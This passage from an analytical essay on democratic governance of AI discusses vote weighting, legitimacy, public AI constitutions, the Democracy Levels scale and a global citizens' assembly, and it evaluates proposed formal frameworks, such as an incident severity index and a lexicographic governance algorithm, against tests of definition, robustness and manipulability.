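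The case for such weights rests on the same reasoning as thresholds based on unequal losses: total benefit is highest if the side with the larger total stake wins. This reasoning doesn't define what counts as a stake. The company may have more money at risk than any patient, and people disagree about whether profits should count in the same way as health. Stakes are also as hard to observe as strength of preference, and people have the same reason to exaggerate them.

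Equal votes also have a value that totals do not measure. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that they can recognise. Everyone can check that each person has one vote, but few could check an estimate that a patient's stake is ten times their own. This is a good reason to use equal votes for general rules and keep weighted votes for decisions that clearly affect some people much more than others.

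### Why a fair rule does not give authority

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen Canadians vote on what a chatbot may tell people in Brazil about medicines. Their voting rule could be anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, but Brazilians would still have no reason to accept the result. These axioms describe how a rule treats the ballots it receives. Legitimacy, which gives people a reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it, also depends on whether the voters had any right to decide for them.

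Expertise doesn't confer this right either. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better is entitled to give orders. Joseph Raz allows an exception when following an authority helps people do what they already have reason to do, but they must be able to judge its track record.

Legislatures delegate decisions to central banks and regulators on similar terms, and can monitor these bodies and take the power back. A panel of AI safety experts could therefore have legitimate authority over test methods if an accountable body could review its work and dismiss it. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit add that people are not free if someone has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person treats them well. By this standard, a company still has uncontrolled power over its users if they cannot contest its AI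 constitution, even if the constitution is excellent.

### Abiri's case for a publicly written AI constitution

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) identifies two obstacles to the legitimacy of AI systems that make decisions about people's lives. The first is opacity. People often can't tell why a system made a particular decision or what general principles it follows. An AI constitution makes the principles public, though individual decisions may remain unexplained. The second is that the system does not belong to a political community whose members argue about their rules and recognise them as their own. A company can't create such a community by writing principles for humanity in general.

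Abiri therefore proposes that each jurisdiction write its own AI constitution, and that developers train every frontier model used there on it. The process would have four stages:

1. The government and schools teach the public about AI and AI constitutions.
2. The public proposes principles and raises concerns, for example in hearings or online.
3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives drafts the text, largely in private so that its members can compromise.
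4. The public debates the draft, and a referendum or elected body ratifies it.

An AI court would then hear complaints that a system had violated the constitution. For example, if a lending system denied loans to qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, the court's ruling would become a precedent that developers could use in training later models, since constantly retraining models already in use would be impractical. Independent auditors would test the models' behaviour. Developers who complied could receive protection from lawsuits, or those who did not could face fines.

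The proposal gives people who disagree with a rule somewhere to challenge it, which a public consultation does not. But the private drafting stage gives a small group power over the agenda. If the public can only accept or reject the draft, and rejection leaves the companies in charge, voters may ratify a text they don't much like, as in the vote on error rates. Abiri's final stage allows further changes before ratification, which would reduce the drafters' power if the public can propose them.

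Abiri also assumes that training on a constitution works as developers intend. In the US, companies might challenge the training requirement as compelled speech. Abiri leaves open how a company should serve countries with conflicting constitutions, and notes that small countries may be unable to enforce theirs.

### The case for companies, experts and legislatures

Many decisions about AI don't need a new democratic process. Ovadya and colleagues, who favour such processes, accept that users should make most choices about how they use AI. People who dislike one company's chatbot can often use another. Defenders of company control add that pursuing profit leads firms to build what people want. This argument is weaker when a product harms people who never bought it, or when users can't easily switch. Ovadya and colleagues consider the moral case for sharing power strongest when a decision substantially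 affects outsiders who can't avoid the effects.

The argument for putting experts in charge is that most people know too little about AI to make technical decisions. This is a good reason to let experts measure a medical chatbot's error rate, but not to let them decide how many errors patients should tolerate. Citizens' assemblies have also handled complicated subjects after hearing from experts.

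Existing legislatures have the best claim to make general rules within a country. They already have an electorate, procedures for setting the agenda and the power to enforce their decisions, and voters can remove their members. Abiri's plan would need legislation in any case. The main drawbacks are that laws can take years, do not apply abroad, and depend on politicians who may be close to the companies they regulate.

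Events in the US show why this case has not persuaded everyone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making such decisions without political accountability. Defenders of legislatures can reply that Americans are free to elect a government with a different policy. This is a fair reply for Americans, but less so for people abroad, who generally cannot vote in US elections.

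### The Democracy Levels

The scale from L0 to L5 that Ovadya and colleagues call the Democracy Levels measures how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Each level moves one more power away from the organisation:

| Level | Power that moves | Example: rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informing decisions | Participants make recommendations, and the company decides how to use them |
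| L2 | Writing the decision | The participants' rules take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Making it binding | The company has no veto, provided the rules are feasible and within the participants' remit |
| L4 | Starting the process | A condition fixed in advance, such as a planned deployment, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Designing the process | Democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

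Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, change and reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's collective alignment project also fits L1, because the company's own reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

Voting axioms don't cover whether an organisation acts on the result. A company could use a rule that satisfies as many axioms as possible, announce the winner, and then do something else. The framework therefore also assesses whether the organisation has committed to the result and has the legal and technical means to keep that commitment. Other criteria cover the process, such as whether participants are well informed and whether outsiders can verify what happened. A third set covers public trust, including whether people know about the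 process and are willing to take part, and whether watchdogs monitor it.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process more power can bind an organisation to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for individual posts because its decisions about them are binding, but its designers did not intend it to represent the public. Its advice on general policy is only L1. Since a company can be at different levels for different decisions, a single overall level would mean little.

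The levels help with agenda control, since L4 stops a company from avoiding a vote by never calling one. But they don't solve the boundary problem, because the framework takes the "constituent population" as an input. A company could reach L5 while consulting only people in its home country.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, argue that such agreement is not enough, because each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the US and China have the same fear about each other. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and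 national governments.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but cooperation is risky. Suppose two governments each get 4 if both slow down. A government that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Slowing down is worthwhile if the probability p that the other will slow down satisfies 4p ≥ 3, or p ≥ 75%. With the same payoffs and six companies that all have to slow down, each would need to be about 94% confident that each of the others will, if it regards their decisions as independent.

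Coercion is unnecessary in this game if the players can trust each other. Landemore and Tang think such trust requires reliable verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' risk thresholds are unlikely to reassure a rival government.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If a government that raced alone got 5 instead of 3, racing would have a higher payoff whatever the other government did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not produce a slowdown. Hendrix quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that Trump sees the game this way. Verification could still help by letting each side threaten to resume racing if the other cheated.

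**Representation.** If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, about 170 would be from China and 40 from the US, and there would probably be nobody from New Zealand. In remarks published by moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang says that random samples of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions. But even 10,000 seats would leave most people uninvited, so Tang wants other ways for them to take part. A random global sample would represent ordinary people far better than a meeting of chief executives. However, its members would have no mandate from the people who were not chosen, and the US government might object to Americans holding only 4% of the seats.

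**Competence.** *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable risks, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had set beforehand. An assembly on the pace of AI could, for example, decide what level of risk should trigger a pause and leave evaluators to estimate the risk. Its members would still depend on experts to explain those estimates, so the choice of experts would matter a great deal.

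**Enforcement** is the proposal's weakest point. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown, and an independent assembly can't compel it to accept one. In the separate August essay, Landemore compares the force of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the Declaration, but governments may face consequences for ignoring it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. In the stag hunt, a penalty that cut the payoff from racing from 3 to 2 would lower the confidence needed from 75% to 50%. But governments would have to impose that penalty, and the US has much of the influence over chip supplies.

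Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for governing AI through a global assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly that would deal with climate first. Either assembly could give people a forum to discuss AI. An assembly would reach L3 on the pace of development only if the companies or their governments also agreed in advance to be bound by its decisions.

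## How to judge a proposed framework

An assembly that wanted to set binding rules for AI would first have to choose a procedure, and many of the available proposals contain formulas. Nine tests help to determine whether a formula makes a proposal precise or only makes it look precise.

| Test | A framework passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | Two people with the same ballots compute the same result | A term in the formula has no definition |
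| Consistent | All its requirements can hold at once | A theorem, or another part of the proposal, rules this out |
| Robust | Its conclusions survive small changes in weights or assumptions | A change that nobody could object to reverses the result |
| Hard to manipulate | Lying gains people little, or many people would have to coordinate | One voter can win by exaggerating, or the organisers can win by choosing the options |
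| Measurable | People can supply the information it needs | It needs forecasts or strengths of preference that nobody can obtain |
| Followed | The finished system does what the vote decided, and outsiders can check | The company can ignore the result, or training loses it |
| Tried | Real people have used it for a decision with consequences | It has only worked in invented examples |
| Contestable | Those affected can appeal, and there is a rule for amending it | Only its designers can change it |
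| Needs its formulas | Removing them would change a decision or lose a guarantee | The same advice would follow from the text alone |

The Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule for city budgets, passes most of these tests. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund, and most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares, described in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026), instead divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

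Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100 and every project costs 20. Six voters approve five projects in the north, and four approve two projects in the south. The usual rule funds all five northern projects. Under equal shares, the northern voters control 60 and the southern voters 40, so the city funds three northern projects and two southern ones.

In Wieliczka, Poland, the method left 18% of voters with none of the projects they approved, compared with 28% under the usual rule. Anyone with the ballots can compute the result, and the town would have built different projects without the formula. The method is weaker at resisting manipulation, because voters may gain by approving only their favourite project.

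Robustness is harder to achieve. Flanigan and Volić describe a simulation in which rules that elect the Condorcet winner chose centrist candidates more often than instant runoff did. The simulation assumed that everyone votes and ranks every candidate. When a later study used more realistic ballots, about 35% of which named only one candidate, the difference largely disappeared. Researchers also found that minor changes to the questions, weights or similarity measure in Smartvote, a Swiss online tool that recommends parties to voters, could substantially change its recommendations.

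A framework shouldn't fail a test just because someone can construct a bad case. For example, one can easily invent an election in which instant runoff elects someone other than the Condorcet winner, but in a database of about 3,000 real elections, instant runoff and Condorcet rules produced the same winner more than 99% of the time, although voters might have behaved differently under another rule.

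A framework can also need information that is impossible to collect. Twenty projects, or 20 principles for a chatbot, can be combined in more than a million ways, and nobody can rank them all. One solution is to ask each voter for a single combination that fits the budget. At least 32 local votes on one platform have used such ballots, but these ballots don't show what voters would choose if they couldn't have their favourite combination.

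### The risk index in *The Last Vote*

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes an Incident Severity Score, from 0 to 1, that measures the danger an AI system poses to democracy. If the score is high, a safety committee could demand changes to the system or suspend it.

The simplest version of the index is a weighted average of four factors, each scored from 0 to 1: impact (how much harm the system does), exploitability (how easily someone could misuse it), replicability (how easily the harm could spread) and exposure (how many people it reaches).

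Suppose a committee has time to investigate one of two systems, which differ only in impact and exposure. System A does severe harm to a few people, with an impact of 0.9 and an exposure of 0.3. System B does moderate harm to more people, with an impact of 0.5 and an exposure of 0.6.

| Weights on impact and exposure | System A | System B | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
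| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 | B |

The order changes when the weight on impact falls below 3/7, or about 43%. Whether severe harm to a few is worse than moderate harm to many is a moral question, but in the index it looks like a technical choice between two reasonable sets of weights.

The formula itself involves a similar choice. Sahoo and Chhawacharia offer a second version for factors that amplify each other:

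1 − (1 − I)^w₁ · (1 − E)^w₂ · (1 − R)^w₃ · (1 − X)^w₄,

where I, E, R and X are the four factors. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on impact and exposure, this version gives A 0.68 and B 0.56, so A is again more severe. It also gives the maximum score of 1 to a harmless system that everyone uses, because an exposure of 1 makes the whole product zero. With equal weights, the average would give the same system 0.25.

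**The full formula.** The complete index covers seven kinds of risk: discrimination, surveillance, election interference, manipulation of opinion, loss of civic participation, capture of institutions, and unforeseen threats. If f₁, …, f₇ are their scores, the index is

σ(b + Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ),

where σ is the S-shaped function used in reward models. The products fᵢfⱼ allow two risks to make each other worse.

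Each risk score is a weighted sum of three sub-scores divided by the length of a vector r, but the paper never defines r, so two people could get different scores from the same inputs. If r contains the three sub-scores, dividing by its length removes the difference between mild and severe risks. With equal weights, three sub-scores of 0.1 give a risk score of 0.58, and so do three of 0.9. If r contains the weights instead, three sub-scores of 0.9 give 1.56, although no risk score may exceed 1.

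**The source of the weights.** Seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities, each propose weights for the risks. Another formula weights each group, based partly on its expertise and on how much the system affects it. The adjustments allowed for impact alone could give one group 3.3 times the weight of another with the same impact score, and the paper does not derive the ranges for these adjustments.

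No step uses the group weights to combine the groups' proposals. The final formula uses coefficients fitted to past incidents, so the groups may have no influence on the score. Fitting the 36 coefficients requires incidents that someone has already scored for severity, and whoever scores them makes the value judgments that the groups were meant to make.

**When the committee must act.** Under the initial thresholds, the emergency response applies if at least 1% of past incidents scored 0.8 or more. Taken literally, this condition ignores the system under review. The committee would have to treat even a harmless system as an emergency if three of 200 past incidents scored that high, but could ignore a system that scores 0.95 if only one did. An appendix instead lets the committee suspend any system that scores above 0.8, which is probably the intention. The paper also describes the thresholds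 as becoming lower as institutions mature, but two of the three rise, from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.6.

**Manipulation and appeals.** If the groups can't agree even after deliberation, the most protective assessment from the affected communities prevails. This protects people whom companies might otherwise ignore, but it also rewards community representatives for exaggerating and refusing to compromise. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their weighting may overlook strategic behaviour and that it is unclear how to identify legitimate representatives. Communities also have what the main text calls a veto, but it is only a right to request an independent review, in which the developer has to show that it has reduced the risk.

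Nobody has tested the index. The planned test would apply it to known failures, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal and China's social credit systems, and check whether it would have triggered action. A formula that gave every system a high score would pass, so the test also needs to include harmless systems.

The best argument for the index is that supposedly neutral assessments hide political choices, while published weights let people dispute those choices. This is a good reason to publish the four-factor average with several sets of weights, but not to use the full formula, because readers can't trace the groups' choices through to the score. Removing all the formulas would change little, since high scores are only meant to start a discussion and the proposal would still contain its checklist of seven risks, its seven groups, the reviews and a six-year plan for introducing them.

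### Democracy as a Governance Algorithm

*Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* (Staunæs, 2026) rejects weighted averages because whoever chooses the weights gains hidden power. It instead puts three requirements in a strict order of priority, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may never harm a human to obey a command.

A governance algorithm D is any procedure that takes in signals (such as votes, protests and the outputs of AI models) and the state of the world, and returns an action, such as a law or a budget. Each D has three scores:

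- Habitability, H(D), measures whether the systems people depend on, from the climate to power grids and courts, stay above a minimum level. It is the highest level that D can maintain, with a chosen degree of confidence, throughout every period of several decades.
- Contestability, C(D), measures how far those whom D governs can see what it does and change it. A procedure that works perfectly but that nobody can change scores zero.
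- Extension, E(D), measures how many of those whom the system already tracks or classifies have some way to influence it. This can include AI agents and parts of nature as well as people.

The first requirement excludes any procedure whose H(D) is below a fixed minimum. Of the remaining procedures, the one with the highest contestability counts as democratic, and extension is used only to break ties. Suppose a city is comparing four procedures for allocating housing benefits with AI, and the minimum H(D) is 0.70.

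| Procedure | Habitability | Contestability | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| X | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

W fails the gate, and Z then wins because it has the highest contestability, although it gives influence to almost nobody who lacked it before. Once Z has passed the gate, its higher habitability doesn't affect the result. The rule is designed this way because one that maximised safety first would always give up political freedom for a slightly safer world.

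The strict order makes the requirements consistent because it determines which one prevails when they conflict. If no procedure passes the gate, Staunæs treats this as a constitutional failure and concludes that the underlying infrastructure has to change.

The results are not robust, however. If the floor dropped to 0.65, W would win, and an error of 0.05 in measuring contestability could make X win instead of Z. Staunæs recognises that measurement errors can change the winner and suggests margins and rules for ties, but margins can create a cycle. If differences in contestability of up to 0.03 count as ties, X ties with Y and beats it on extension, and Y ties with Z and beats it on extension. But X and Z differ by 0.04, so Z beats X on contestability. The city then has the same problem that Ana, Boris and Chen had with the medical chatbot.

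Two people could also calculate very different scores, because the paper describes what should raise contestability and extension but gives no formula for either. If people can appeal 80% of decisions but only 10% of appeals succeed, one assessor could put contestability at 0.8 and another at 0.1. Habitability has a more exact definition, but calculating it requires forecasting how whole societies will develop over decades.

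Someone who wants to manipulate the result can choose convenient measures or raise the floor until it excludes a rival. One useful safeguard is that deleting people from the records does not remove them from the extension score if the system still affects them. Staunæs also requires the measures to be public and open to challenge, but does not claim to have solved the problem of gaming. The floor and the time horizon would be in a public file that records every change. This is a good start on contestability, but the proposal doesn't specify who votes on a change or what majority it needs.

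The word "democratic" is also relative here. If the only procedures that pass the gate are two autocracies, the slightly more contestable one counts as democratic. Staunæs accepts this and calls the framework "a diagnostic tool, not a certificate of legitimacy."

The framework was part of an art installation in Linz, Austria, in early 2026, where chatbots prompted with the three requirements played political characters. The installation dramatised conflicts between the requirements, but no public body used it to make a decision. The idea that no gain in extension can make up for a loss of contestability does depend on the structure of the rule. But a single sentence can express that idea, so the rest of the notation adds little until someone defines the scores.

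### Stating wider demands as axioms

Both proposals are meant to capture demands that go beyond how a rule treats ballots, such as the ability to inspect or appeal a decision. *Axiomatic Choice* offers a more exact way to state such demands. Abramowitz and Mattei describe a decision as a triple (x, f, y), where x is the profile, f is the rule and y = f(x) is the outcome. An axiom is the set of decisions that satisfy a demand. The profile and outcome can be anything, including written statements.

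The framework classifies demands by the parts of the decision they depend on:

| Depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| Profile | At least half of the panel must vote |
| Rule | The rule must treat all voters alike |
| Outcome | The chatbot must not diagnose patients |
| Profile and outcome | The outcome must not be one that everybody likes less than another option |
| Rule and outcome | Majority rule must decide, unless the outcome is a ban, in which case any rule will do |
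| Profile and rule, or all three | If the company's representative votes, the decision must be unanimous; otherwise a majority is enough |

This classification shows what an auditor needs to see, since the ballots and outcome alone don't show which rule produced the outcome. Suppose a company elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and uses the Borda count otherwise. In a vote with no Condorcet winner, it announces that it used the Borda count. A user who only wants the option with the most Borda points to win has lost nothing. But a user who wants the company to use the Borda count in every vote has been misled, and only an audit of the rule itself would reveal that the company would have elected a Condorcet winner if there had been one.

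Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that a group can follow an axiom's instructions and still violate the axiom. For example, an odd axiom might require a company to use the rule "always release" if most voters favour releasing a model, and the rule "never release" otherwise. A company that tries to obey will release the model exactly when a majority favours it. But that is majority rule, which is neither of the two required rules, so none of the company's decisions satisfy the axiom. This can't happen when an axiom concerns only the rule, or only the profile and outcome, but it can when people combine demands for a fair procedure with demands for a fair result.

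The framework easily passes the first test, but it is a language for stating demands and doesn't determine which ones a society should adopt. Finding out what people demand and translating their words into axioms is also an open problem. For example, a resident who asks for "a fair process" could mean any of several rows in the table.

### The main proposals compared

In the table, "Part" means that a proposal only partly passes a test, "?" means that there is too little evidence, and "–" means that the test does not apply.

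| Proposal | Defined | Consistent | Robust | Hard to manipulate | Measurable | Followed | Tried | Contestable | Needs its formulas | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia) | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No | Part | No | The full score contains an undefined term, and nobody has tested it |
| *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* (Staunæs) | No | Yes | No | No | No | ? | No | Part | Part | The strict order prevents deadlock, but two of the three scores have no formula |
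| *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei) | Yes | – | – | – | Part | – | No | – | Yes | It states demands exactly but leaves open how to collect them |
| Counting axiom violations (Bachmann and colleagues) | Part | Part | ? | ? | Part | Yes | No | – | Yes | It checks a chatbot's actual answers, but has no benchmarks and leaves the stakeholders unspecified |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | Yes | It has the best possible guarantee on distortion, but the developer chooses the annotators |
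| Axiom of Consent (Farzulla) | Part | No | Part | No | No | ? | No | Part | Part | Both a change and the default can lack the consent of someone they bind |
| International AGI project (MacAskill) | Part | Part | No | No | Yes | ? | Part | Part | Yes | The US could have 52% or 78% of the votes, depending on which equity counts |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core (Dong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Part | ? | Part | No | Yes | It provably protects united minorities, but assumes that voters are honest |
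| Axioms for amending thresholds (Abramowitz and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | They determine every amendment, but the final threshold depends on the first |
| Generative social choice (Fish and colleagues) | Part | Yes | Part | ? | Yes | ? | Part | Part | Yes | It represents groups in proportion to their size if the language model predicts their views well |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Part | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Real voters shaped a trained model, but grouping them differently could change the principles |
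| Democracy Levels (Ovadya and colleagues) | Part | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | – | They show how much power a company has given up, but not how to count votes |
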